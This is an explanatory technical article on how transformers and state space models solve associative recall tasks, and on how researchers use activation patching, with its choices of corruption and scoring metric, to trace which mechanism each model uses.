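# Tracing how language models perform associative recall with causal interventions

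## The recall task and the models that attempt it

Associative recall is a memory task for language models and other neural networks that process sequences. The network receives a list of pairs, each made of a key and a value, and after the list one of the keys again. It has to output the value that stood with that key. On one line:

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C → 3

The letters are keys and the digits are values. Each listed pair consists of a *key token* and a *value token*, and the repeated key at the end is the *query token*. Here the query token is the second C, and the answer is 3 because 3 follows C in the list. Experimenters pair keys with values at random for each new list, so a network cannot have learnt in training that C goes with 3 and has to get the answer from the input.

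Ordinary text poses the same problem whenever a reader must keep track of who ordered what. *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text in which John had chicken and Mary had pork, and the model must then name the person who ate the chicken. Text is harder in that other words can come between the person and the dish, whereas in the synthetic list a value always comes right after its key.

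Researchers use activation patching to study how a network performs the recall task, since accuracy only measures whether it succeeds. They overwrite some of the network's internal activity partway through a computation and observe the effect on its answer.

### One query or many

The line above is the single-query form. Arora, Rathi and colleagues use a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, in which no token serves as both key and value, and lists of 32 pairs. A divider token and one query token follow each list, so the network processes 66 tokens and the experimenters score a single prediction.

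A different Arora is the first author of the paper behind the other common form. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, proposed multi-query associative recall, or MQAR, in which several keys come back at various later positions and the network must answer at each of them. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, fill the space between the queries with random tokens, which gives lines such as this:

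A 2 C 3 F 9 C 8 5 A 6 F

The first six tokens are the list. The correct outputs are 3 at the second C, 2 at the second A and 9 at the second F. Everything else after the list is random filler and doesn't count toward the score. At each position *i*, if the same token occurred at an earlier position *j*, the network must output the token at position *j* + 1. Single-query recall is the special case with one query immediately after the list.

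The second form was introduced because the first had become misleadingly easy. Earlier synthetic tests put one query at a fixed position and used fewer than 50 different tokens, and several architectures without attention passed them but still recalled poorly in real text. The MQAR generator in *Zoology* therefore uses 8,192 different tokens, half of them keys and half values, and draws the distance between a key and its repeat from a power law. This imitates real text, where most repeats of a two-token phrase fall within 100 tokens of the earlier occurrence. On sequences of 64 to 512 tokens, two-layer attention models solved the task at every length with vectors of 64 numbers per token, while the attention-free models needed vectors whose size grew roughly in proportion to the sequence length.

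The single-query form is convenient for causal experiments because researchers have only one answer to measure, and changing one particular key in the list should stop the model from producing it.

### Scoring an answer

A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and there are two ways to score this output. *Accuracy* is the share of lists on which the correct value has the highest probability. *Likelihood* is the probability of the correct value, averaged over lists. If a model gives the correct value a probability of 0.40 and spreads the other 0.60 thinly over many wrong values, the list counts as correct for accuracy but contributes only 0.40 to the likelihood average.

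Likelihood and accuracy are often close in practice. Arora, Rathi and colleagues report a likelihood of 90.3% and an accuracy of 91.25% for their best two-layer Mamba, a state space model of the kind described below. Their evaluation set has 320 lists, so 91.25% is 292 correct answers. For Based, a hybrid that alternates short convolutions with a variant of attention that needs less compute, they report 98.9% and 99.06%. Likelihood is more useful when researchers intervene on the network, because it also reflects damage too small to change the top-ranked token.

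The baseline for either score is a network that has learned that the answer is always one of the listed values, but not which value belongs to which key. With 32 pairs, such a network is right one time in 32, or about 3%. Its likelihood is also about 3% if it spreads its probability evenly over the listed values. A blind guess over 8,192 tokens is right about 0.01% of the time, so a network can score some 250 times better than a blind guess without any recall.

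The floor rises when values can repeat within a list. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, a preprint without peer review, draw values from only 26 tokens. For *K* pairs and *V* possible values, picking a random listed value succeeds with probability

$$\frac{1}{K} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)\frac{1}{V}.$$

The second term covers cases where the guess picks the wrong pair but that pair happens to hold the right value. With 32 pairs and 26 values, the two terms add up to about 0.068, the figure Boesch and Wee report for the best strategy that ignores the pairing. With thousands of possible values, the second term is close to zero.

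### How the task became a standard test

Neural networks that store and retrieve associations go back to Willshaw and colleagues (1969) and Hopfield (1982). The list-and-query task is more recent. In *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016) gave recurrent networks strings such as c9k8j3f1??c, for which the correct answer is 9. Koren and colleagues credit them with introducing the task, though *Zoology* also cites a version in the 2014 work on neural Turing machines.

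An ordinary recurrent network has to hold the whole list in one vector of activity, *h*. Ba and colleagues added a second, temporary memory: a matrix of "fast weights" *M* that decays at every step and takes in the current activity,

$$M_t = \lambda M_{t-1} + \eta\, h_t h_t^{\top}.$$

Multiplying a new vector by this matrix returns a sum of earlier activity vectors, each weighted by its similarity to the new one and by how recent it is, which is close to attention. With 20 recurrent units, a standard LSTM network gave the wrong digit on 60.81% of test strings and the fast-weight network on 1.81%. With 50 units the LSTM's error fell to 1.85%, so the smaller LSTM had lacked memory. If the test strings had four pairs, as the printed examples do, picking one of the listed digits at random would be right about a third of the time, so the smaller LSTM's 39% accuracy was only slightly better than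 guessing.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used the task to design a new layer, H3. They trained two-layer models on lists with a vocabulary of 10 tokens, where they put random guessing at 25%. Attention scored 100%, and two existing state space models scored 86.0% and 78.0%. Fu and colleagues argued that the weaker models lacked two abilities, remembering a token after a particular event and comparing tokens across the sequence. They built H3 to supply both, and it scored 99.8%. They also compared the models on real text from the OpenWebText corpus, using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. H3 had a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 24.9 and 24.0 for the two older models and 20.6 for a Transformer.

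*Zoology* gave the strongest evidence linking recall to the quality of language models. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 17 models on the Pile, a large text corpus, and found that attention models had a perplexity up to 2.1 points lower than gated convolutions, a family of attention-free architectures that includes H3. They then identified the tokens that a model could predict by recall. A token counted if it completed a two-token phrase that had already occurred in the same text and was rare enough in the training data that the model had probably not memorised it. These tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the perplexity gap on average, ranging from 58% to 100% across the gated-convolution models. On these tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a gated convolution with 1.4 billion.

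The 82% covers only literal repeats, so it misses recall through a synonym or a paraphrase. It is also a correlation, but an experiment in the same paper provides some causal evidence. Adding attention to three layers of a simple convolution model with about 360 million parameters closed 85% of the gap on the recall tokens. The added attention could act only on tokens that had occurred before.

### The parts inside the models

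A language model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is called the model's width or dimension. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. One part of a typical layer moves information between token positions. The other part, a small feed-forward network or MLP, works on each position separately, though Mamba has no MLP. The output of either part at one position is called an *activation*.

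Layers add to what is already there. At each position a running vector goes from the bottom of the network to the top, and every layer reads it and adds its own output:

$$x_i^{(\ell+1)} = x_i^{(\ell)} + f_\ell\big(x_1^{(\ell)}, \ldots, x_i^{(\ell)}\big).$$

This running vector is the *residual stream*, an idea that course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, trace to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The residual stream is useful for causal experiments because a single vector carries everything that later layers can use about a position, and an experimenter can record and replace that vector.

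**Attention** is how a Transformer moves information between positions. From the residual stream at each position, an attention head computes a query vector *q*, a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*. These are internal quantities, and despite the names they are distinct from the key, value and query tokens of the task. The output at position *i* is

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

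where *d* is the dimension and the softmax makes the weights positive with a sum of 1. In words, the head compares position *i* with itself and every earlier position and copies information from those that match, in proportion to the match. All earlier positions stay available, which makes recall easy and long texts expensive: the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length.

Matching the query token C to the C in the list is not enough to solve the recall task, because the answer is the next token, 3. Some part of the network also has to connect the 3 with the C before it.

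**A state space model** keeps no such access to earlier positions. It carries the past forward in a state *h* of fixed size, which it updates at every token:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B u_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t.$$

Here *u* is the input, *y* is the output, and *A*, *B* and *C* are matrices, unrelated to the letters in the example list. In older models of this kind, the matrices are the same for every token. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) makes the update depend on the current token, so the model can keep some information and discard the rest. This selection depends largely on a learned step size, which shrinks the old state when it is large and preserves it when it is small (*PerfMamba*, 2025).

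A fixed-size state keeps memory use constant as the text grows, but it can hold only a limited amount of information. Koren and colleagues show that reliable recall needs a state whose size grows in proportion to the number of pairs and to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. By a rough count, identifying one of 4,096 possible values takes 12 bits, so the values in a 32-pair list take 384 bits, not counting the keys. But in Boesch and Wee's experiments, a width of 128 was enough for every recurrent design to solve every list length they tried, and the designs differed only when the state was small.

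**A short convolution** is a much smaller component. It replaces the vector at each position with a weighted mix of that vector and the few before it:

$$y_i = \sum_{j=0}^{w-1} c_j \odot u_{i-j},$$

where ⊙ means multiplication number by number. The width *w* is 4 in a standard Mamba layer, and the weights *c* are the same whatever the tokens are. Mamba applies this filter just before the state space step. On the example list it mixes the 3 with the C next to it, which is the connection that matching alone leaves out.

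This filter adds nothing to the recurrent state, but it had the largest effect of the components that Boesch and Wee switched on and off. With 32 pairs, it raised the accuracy of a small Mamba-2 from 0.151 to 0.592, and that of Gated DeltaNet, another fixed-state design, from 0.518 to 0.983. The gain for Gated DeltaNet depends heavily on training. With better learning rates, the filter raised its accuracy only from 0.870 to 0.999.

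A network can connect a value with its key in more than one place. In induction, it makes the connection while processing the list, and the query token retrieves the result later. In direct retrieval, a single layer writes the answer at the query token, with no intermediate step stored between layers. Arora, Rathi and colleagues found that architectures with similar accuracy can differ in which of these mechanisms they use.

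## Ways a model can solve recall and the trace each one leaves

Patching an activation and measuring the probability of the correct answer can distinguish two mechanisms only if they would produce different probabilities, so an experimenter needs to specify the candidate mechanisms first. On the list A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, every candidate has to associate the 3 with the C before it, then retrieve that association from the C at the end. The candidates differ in which component performs each step and where the association is stored in between.

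### Induction in two attention layers

An attention head matches positions and copies content, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, wrote its equations so that the two operations come apart. Leaving out the scaling factor,

$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\big(x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j\big), \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

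An attention head's *W_Q* and *W_K* matrices produce the query and key vectors, which determine which positions the head takes information from. Its *W_V* matrix produces the value vectors, and *W_O* writes the result back. Together, *W_V* and *W_O* determine what the head moves.

In the example, the first C is at position 3, its value at position 4 and the query token at position 9. Layers are numbered from 0. In layer 0, a head attends from each position to the one just before it and adds a copy of what it finds there:

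$$x_i^{(1)} = x_i^{(0)} + W_O^{0} W_V^{0}\, x_{i-1}^{(0)} .$$

The vector at position 4 now contains both its own token, 3, and a copy of C. The two can occupy different directions, so they need not interfere. The head does this at every position, so F also receives a copy of 3, but this is harmless because no query ever matches that copy.

In layer 1, another head compares the query token with every position. If *e*(*t*) is the vector for token *t*, the match score between position 9 and position *j* now includes the term

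$$e(t_9)^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, W_O^{0} W_V^{0}\; e(t_{j-1}),$$

which a trained model makes large when the two tokens are the same. The only position with a C just before it is position 4, so nearly all the attention goes there. The head then copies the 3 from position 4 to the query token, and the output layer gives 3 a high probability. Elhage and colleagues call the layer 1 head an *induction head*. Its key vectors are in effect shifted by one token, so a search for C ends at the token after C.

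Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found this arrangement in the weights of a small trained model with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLPs. The first layer attended mainly to the previous position, the second layer attended mainly to the token that the first had retrieved, and the model output mainly what the second layer had retrieved. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two such layers are enough. In its construction, the first head uses only relative position and the second uses only the content of the tokens.

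Recall in attention models depends on position. When Arora, Rathi and colleagues trained attention models without position embeddings, the vectors that mark each token's position, accuracy on 32-pair lists fell from 100% to 5.62%, close to the guessing baseline of about 3%.

### Why one attention layer is not enough

At the input to layer 0, the vector at position 4 contains the digit 3 and its position, but nothing about C. A single layer can match the query to the C at position 3, but it then copies C from there, not the digit. It can also attend to the digits, but nothing distinguishes the one that belongs to C from the others.

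According to Elhage and colleagues, each head in such a layer instead raises the probability of certain next tokens given the present token and one earlier token. Where the head attends depends on both tokens, but what it promotes depends only on the earlier one. A head that learns "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" therefore also promotes "keep … in bay". With random pairings, this kind of rule can at best promote all the listed values equally, which gives the 3% floor.

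A very large single layer could escape this by carrying the whole list to the last position and leaving the lookup to the output step. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that one layer does need a size that grows in proportion to the list. Their proof uses a list in which the values are 0 or 1 and every key is 0 except one, which is a question mark:

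0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ? → 1

Suppose Alice has the *k* values and Bob knows where the question mark is. If Alice can send Bob only one message and does not know which value he needs, she must send at least *k* bits.

A one-layer attention model that solved the task would give them a shortcut. Each token's contribution to the weighted sum at the last position depends only on that token, its position and the query token. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of her values and send Bob the subtotal. He adds the contributions of the keys and reads off the answer. For *h* heads, vectors of *m* numbers and *p* bits per number, the subtotal takes on the order of *h* × *m* × *p* bits. Since fewer than *k* bits can never be enough,

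$$h\,m\,p \;\ge\; \frac{k}{C}$$

for some constant *C*.

The shortcut fails with two layers because, after layer 0, the vector at a value token depends on the key next to it, so the sum no longer splits into Alice's part and Bob's part. A two-layer model needs only a fixed number of heads, a fixed width, and precision that grows with the logarithm of the length. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the two-layer result to keys several tokens long.

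The theorem has little bearing on lists as short as those in the experiments. A list of 32 binary values contains 32 bits, and one head of width 256 with 32-bit numbers can carry 8,192 bits. Arora, Rathi and colleagues nevertheless found that one-layer attention models failed to learn the task. A likely reason is that the theorem allows the model any output function, including one that unpacks a whole list from a single vector, and a small trained network has no such function.

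### How induction heads form in training

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 Transformers through training. They identified induction heads by testing every head on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token, and raises the probability that the model predicts that token next. In models with more than one layer, these heads appeared abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens.

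Over the same stretch of training, the models became much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the drop in prediction loss from the 50th token of a text to the 500th. The drop grew from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) to about 0.4 and then stayed there. One-layer models did not develop the heads and improved much less.

For large models this evidence is correlational, and sometimes based on only 15 snapshots of training. Olsson and colleagues point out that the models may have gained a general ability to combine layers at that moment, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together. The evidence is much stronger for small attention-only models, because removing the induction heads removed almost all of the effect.

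*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports another ablation, on a two-layer model trained to 99.99% accuracy. Cutting the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output, while keeping the second layer's activations unchanged, lowered accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. The first layer's heads therefore contributed to accuracy almost entirely through what they supplied to the second layer.

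To explain why the process takes time, Muşat and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer model that starts with all weights at zero. They proved that training can move the weights in only 19 independent directions, whatever the model's size. Three of these make up the induction head: previous-token attention in the first layer, matching in the second, and output of the retrieved value. They emerge in the reverse of the order in which the finished model uses them, with output first and previous-token attention last.

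The model learns the output step first. Before any attention has formed, the layers return an average of everything in the list, and passing this average on is already better than outputting nothing because it includes the correct value. The model learns matching next, helped by the weak trace of each key that even an untrained first layer leaves at the value token. Once matching works, training strongly pushes the first layer to attend to the previous token, which it learns to do last. For *N* pairs, learning the output step takes training time proportional to *N* and learning the whole mechanism takes time proportional to *N*², so doubling the list roughly quadruples the training needed.

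The proof of these times assumes that only the three parameters can change and that all input vectors are at right angles to each other, so the exact rate may not carry over to ordinary models. The result still suggests caution about low scores, because a model near the 3% floor may have an architecture that cannot support induction, or it may just not have been trained for long enough.

### Direct retrieval from a fixed-size state

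A recurrent layer cannot go back to position 4 when the query arrives, so it has to store the pairs as they come in. One way is to keep a matrix *S* and add to it the outer product of a value vector and a key vector, which is the matrix that results from multiplying a column by a row:

$$S_i = S_{i-1} + v_i\, k_{i-1}^{\top}, \qquad y_i = S_i\, q_i .$$

Here *v* comes from the current token and *k* from the one before it. The fast-weight memory of Ba and colleagues was an early relative of this scheme. Leaving out the products that straddle two pairs, the state at the end of the example list is

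$$S = v_2 k_A^{\top} + v_3 k_C^{\top} + v_9 k_F^{\top} + v_1 k_D^{\top},$$

where the subscripts now name tokens. If the query vector for C equals its key vector, the readout is

$$S\,k_C = v_3\,(k_C \cdot k_C) + v_2\,(k_A \cdot k_C) + v_9\,(k_F \cdot k_C) + v_1\,(k_D \cdot k_C).$$

When the key vectors are at right angles to each other, every term except the first is zero and the result is the vector for 3. The layer writes that vector at the query token, and no later layer has to look anything up.

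At most *d* vectors of *d* numbers can all be at right angles to each other, so lists with more than *d* pairs cause interference. With random key vectors of 64 numbers, each wrong value typically comes through at about an eighth of the strength of the right one. The right value still stands out on a short list, but interference accumulates as pairs are added.

A cleverer layout of the state can reduce the interference but cannot remove the limit. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, considered every model that updates a fixed-size state token by token and computes its output from that state, which covers Mamba, LSTMs and linear attention, a cheaper variant of attention. The task was to repeat a random string of *L* tokens from an alphabet of *D*. If the state has *M* possible settings, the model can produce at most *M* different outputs, but there are *D^L*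 strings. It must therefore fail on at least a share

$$1 - \frac{M}{D^{L}}$$

of them. To get even half right, it needs a state of at least *L* log₂ *D* − 1 bits.

This proof is about copying, but a similar counting argument applies to recall when the query comes after the list. The query could contain any key, so the state has to preserve all the values. Jelassi and colleagues tested the effect of order by training models on a lookup task with strings of up to 30 tokens. Mamba and the LSTM did poorly on longer strings when the key came at the end. They generalised perfectly when it came at the start, since they only had to store the key until a match appeared.

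They also gave pretrained models a phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a Transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba with 2.8 billion.

Capacity probably doesn't fully explain such gaps. In a related test on copying text, Jelassi and colleagues note that the larger Mamba models still did worse, even though their state had enough bits to hold the input. Small recall tasks also need few bits. A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers has 32,000 bits, far more than the values in a 32-pair list take up.

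The capacity limit in this work comes from the fixed-size state. Arora, Rathi and colleagues cite the work as showing that direct retrieval has a lower capacity than induction, but the limit applies equally to a model that performs induction with linear attention, as their own Based models do.

### Joining neighbours with a short convolution

The update for *S* requires the key's vector to be available when the value arrives. A general recurrent network can hold the last key in its state for one step. In a layer like Mamba's, what the layer adds to its state at each token depends only on its input at that token, so another component must first mix the key into that input. A short convolution can do this, and a width of 2 is enough to put both 3 and C into the input at position 4. A component with a longer reach, such as attention or a recurrent state, then only has to retrieve the value.

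Olsson and colleagues had already tried a version of this inside attention. They let each head blend every key vector with the one before it,

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1},$$

where training sets the number *α* and the function *σ* keeps the blend between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models acquired the ability to use earlier text that ordinary one-layer models lack, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training. The second attention layer is therefore not essential to induction. What matters is that the key vector at the value token contains information about the token before it.

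A convolution is less flexible than attention for making this connection because its fixed weights can join tokens only at short, fixed distances. This suits the synthetic list better than ordinary text.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

To tell these mechanisms apart, Arora, Rathi and colleagues corrupt the key in the list but not the query. In the example, A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C might become A 2 B 3 F 9 D 1 C. The list no longer contains a C, so the probability of 3 drops. They then restore the original run's activation at one token position in the input to layer 1 and measure how much the probability of 3 recovers. This input is the residual stream just after layer 0 has added its output, so the position that restores the probability shows how much of the recall layer 0 had completed.

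If recovery occurs at the value token, layer 0 had already moved information about C there and layer 1 uses it, which is induction. If recovery occurs at the query token, layer 0 had already done the retrieval. If it occurs at the key token, layer 0 had left the information about C where it was, and layer 1 performs the entire recall.

| Mechanism | State of the computation at the input to layer 1 | Key token restored | Value token restored | Query token restored |
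|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction with two attention layers | The vector at 3 contains a copy of C | No recovery | Recovery | No recovery |
| Short convolution in layer 0, retrieval in layer 1 | The vector at 3 contains a mixture of 3 and C | No recovery | Recovery | No recovery |
| Direct retrieval by layer 0, with or without a convolution inside the layer | The query token's vector contains the answer | No recovery | No recovery | Recovery |
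| Direct retrieval by layer 1, with or without a convolution inside the layer | Only the key token's own vector contains C | Recovery | No recovery | No recovery |

"No recovery" means the likelihood stays near its level in the corrupted run, which may not be zero. If none of the three positions restores the answer, the model may not have learned the task, or layer 0 may have spread the information over several positions or moved it to another token.

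The test measures only what passes between layers, so a layer that joins C and 3 with a convolution and then retrieves the 3 from its state leaves the same trace as one that retrieves it in some other way. Mamba performs both steps within a layer, and separating them requires interventions inside that layer.

Recovery at the query token is also ambiguous because the restored state could hold either the answer or only its location. Elhage and colleagues mention a second algorithm for induction, called pointer arithmetic, that is available to models whose residual stream contains position embeddings. Layer 0 finds the earlier C and copies its position to the query token, and layer 1 then attends to the position after it. Restoring the query token would bring back the answer here too. Changing the value in the corrupted list from 3 to 7 would separate the two cases, because the model would then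 output 7 if the restored state holds a pointer and 3 if it holds the answer.

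## How to run an activation patch on a recall task

To tell recall mechanisms apart, an experimenter corrupts one listed key and then restores single activations from the original run. Here the toy list is A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, and H, a key that occurs nowhere else, replaces the listed C:

A 2 H 3 F 9 D 1 C

Most activation patching conventions come from two papers. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared ways to corrupt the input and score the result. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explained what each kind of patch is evidence for. Zhang and Nanda tested only Transformers with up to 6 billion parameters. Arora, Rathi and colleagues later applied the method to state space models.

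### The procedure

1. Run the model on the original list. Note the probability of 3 and store the activation at every site, where a site is one component at one token position.
2. Run the model on the corrupted list and note the probability of 3 again. If it has hardly fallen, the corruption did not remove anything the model relies on, and there is nothing to restore.
3. Run the corrupted list once more. When the computation reaches the chosen site, overwrite the activation there with the stored one and let the model compute everything after it as usual.
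4. Record the probability of 3 in this patched run, which is the restored likelihood.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every site, then repeat the whole procedure on many lists and average.

In pseudocode, with `run` returning the probability of 3:

```
original  = [A, 2, C, 3, F, 9, D, 1, C]
corrupted = [A, 2, H, 3, F, 9, D, 1, C]

p_original  = run(original, store_in=saved)
p_corrupted = run(corrupted)

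for site in sites:
    p_restored[site] = run(corrupted, overwrite={site: saved[site]})
```

Patches whose results are known in advance are good tests of the code. At the input to layer 0, the key token's activation is the vector for C, so restoring it turns the corrupted list back into the original and must give full recovery. Restoring the last layer's output at the query token must also give full recovery, because the model computes its answer from that vector alone. Patches at the first two tokens must change nothing, since activations there depend only on the tokens up to that point, which are the same in both lists. The informative sites lie between these extremes, which is why Arora, Rathi and colleagues patch the input to layer 1 in their two-layer models.

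The experiments used pyvene, an open-source library that stores and overwrites activations inside PyTorch models. Mamba needed extra work because its fast implementation does not expose the activations within a layer. Its trained weights were loaded into a plain PyTorch version, which was confirmed to perform the same as the fast one before any intervention.

### Choosing the corruption

If a component has the same activation in the clean and corrupted runs, restoring that activation has no effect. The choice of corruption therefore determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from the same sentence about the Louvre locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version locates the parts that represent the language.

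Unlike changing the query token, changing the listed key in the recall task can show whether layer 0 has already retrieved the answer or layer 1 still has to look it up. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) changes the query token in a pair for induction in ordinary text: "Today, Claire visited the library. There Cl", which the model should continue with "aire", and the same text ending in "Tr". On the toy list, changing the final C to F would make 9 the correct answer. But restoring the original query token's vector at the input to layer 1 would then bring back the 3 in both cases, because that vector contains C.

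Replacing C with H has a drawback of its own. It leaves a query without a match, which the model never met in training. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps that produce another valid example of the task, and exchanging two keys would do that:

A 2 F 3 C 9 D 1 C → 9

Suppose a model that uses induction runs on this list, and the experimenter restores the vector at the 3. That vector now contains C, but so does the vector at the 9. The query matches both, so the model should divide its probability between 3 and 9, and recovery would be only about half even if the mechanism worked perfectly. The single replacement makes the input slightly unnatural, but its result is easier to interpret when the goal is to locate one link between a key and a value.

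If no suitable replacement token exists, random noise can be used instead. Meng and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 to find where GPT-2 stores facts. They added noise to the vectors of the words that name the subject. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment but swapped in a different subject instead of adding noise, the clear peak in the patching effect around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL largely disappeared. Across their settings for this model, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps.

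A likely reason comes from a second task, indirect object identification. The model reads that John and Mary went somewhere and that John gave something to someone, and it should continue with "Mary". On intact sentences, the heads that copy the answer gave Mary an average attention weight of 0.58. After a swap, they attended just as strongly to the other name. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Noise disrupted the copying mechanism as well as removing the information it needed. Restoring a group of earlier heads recovered the whole effect under swaps but only about half of it under noise.

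Experimenters can also overwrite an activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset, which requires no second input. This is called ablation, and it removes everything the component contributes, whether or not it concerns the link between C and 3. Zero also has no special meaning inside a network. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) argues for using activations from another input because zeros and averages can take a model far from any state it reaches in normal use.

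### Restoring an answer and breaking one

The procedure above copies an original activation into a corrupted run. If the model outputs 3 again, the restored activation was *sufficient* to recover the answer. The reverse experiment copies a corrupted activation into an intact run. If the model no longer outputs 3, the original activation was *necessary*. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first experiment denoising and the second noising, and they warn against treating the two as symmetric.

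A small circuit shows the difference. Two components, X and Y, feed a third, Z, which produces the answer. Z needs both inputs in the AND case and only one, from either component, in the OR case. The corruption disables both X and Y.

| Circuit | Restore X or Y alone in the corrupted run | Corrupt X or Y alone in the intact run |
|---|---|---|
| Z needs X AND Y | The answer stays wrong, because the other input is still corrupted | The answer breaks |
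| Z needs X OR Y | The answer returns | The answer survives, because the other input still works |

Restoration therefore misses both inputs of an AND circuit, and corruption misses both inputs of an OR circuit.

Recall by induction requires a copy of C at both the value token and the query token, because the layer 1 head matches the two. If the experimenter changed the listed key to H and the query to A, restoring either position alone would fail. Restoring only the value token would leave A as the query, so the model would answer 2. If only the query token were restored, the head would have no copy of C to match it with. Changing only the listed key avoids this problem because the query token is still C.

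Two heads in layer 1 form an OR when both copy the 3 to the query token and either copy is enough to produce the answer. Corrupting only one of them leaves the answer unchanged, so the necessity test misses that head even though it copies the 3. Backup heads, which take over when another head fails, cause the same kind of error.

A successful restoration also reflects more than the component at the patched site, because an activation from the original run carries the results of all the intact computation before it. If restoring the vector at the value token brings back the 3, that vector held enough information, but the patch does not identify which part of layer 0 put it there. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, restoration finds a *cross-section* of the circuit, while corruption finds its *members*. Arora, Rathi and colleagues restore activations in their recall experiments, so their results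 identify where sufficient information passes between layers but do not give a full list of the components the model needs.

### Where to patch

Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large sites and then moving to smaller ones. The largest site at a token is the residual stream. The outputs of a layer's two parts, such as attention and the MLP, come next. Arora, Rathi and colleagues patched the input and output of the whole layer and of each part.

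Experimenters can also patch finer sites, such as the output of a single attention head, the head's query, key or value vector alone, or the output of the short convolution inside a Mamba layer. They can patch just part of a vector too, but then they need a method for choosing the part.

In a two-layer attention model that uses induction, restoring only the output of layer 0's attention at the value token should work as well as restoring the whole layer 1 input there, because layer 0's attention brought C to that token. If that patch recovered only half the likelihood, the next component to test would be the MLP in layer 0.

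Patching a small site can have an effect too weak to see, so some experimenters patch several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint patch gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects, respectively. The peak may be higher because the layers work together, so it is an effect of the whole window, not of the layer at its centre.

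### Scoring the patched run

Likelihood is easy to interpret, but it responds unevenly to changes in the model's raw scores. A model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token and converts the logits into probabilities. Adding 2 to the logit of the correct answer multiplies its odds by about 7.4. An answer that starts at a probability of 0.1% rises to only 0.7%, while one that starts at 27% rises to 73%. A component that always adds the same amount to the logit can therefore look negligible or decisive, depending on how probable the answer already was.

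Likelihood is also poor at detecting components that suppress the correct answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the correct name had a probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. A head known to suppress the answer scored −0.022, within the normal spread of the other heads. The recall task has the same problem, because attention models in the experiments of Arora, Rathi and colleagues give the correct value a probability of about 0.05 after the corruption, and a patch can lower it only slightly.

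Accuracy is even coarser. If four components each supply a quarter of the evidence for the 3, accuracy may change only for the one that happens to push the 3 into first place, so that the other three seem to contribute nothing.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the *logit difference*, the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer. The logits are a nearly linear function of the residual stream, so equal contributions to the stream get nearly equal credit. The subtraction also cancels anything that raises the logits of all digits equally. But this metric needs a specific wrong answer, and the list with H has none. An experimenter could subtract the average logit of the other listed values instead, or swap two keys and accept that this creates a competing match.

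To compare models, researchers rescale any of these scores to a *restored fraction*:

$$\text{restored fraction} = \frac{\text{restored} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{original} - \text{corrupted}} .$$

The restored fraction is 0 when the patch has no effect and 1 when it fully restores the original likelihood. For the Mamba with an original likelihood of 90.3%, Arora, Rathi and colleagues report a corrupted likelihood of 4.9%. Restoring the query token at the layer 1 input gives 90.3%, a fraction of 1. Restoring the value token gives 5.4%, a fraction of about 0.006. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the fraction can fall outside this range, because a patch may raise the likelihood above its original value or push it below its corrupted value.

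The restored fraction is meaningless when the model has not learned the task. H3 with 128 numbers per token has a likelihood of 1.8% on the original input, 1.0% on the corrupted input, and 1.8% again when the key token is restored. The restored fraction is therefore 1, even though the model performs worse than guessing among the listed values. Arora, Rathi and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the three likelihoods themselves.

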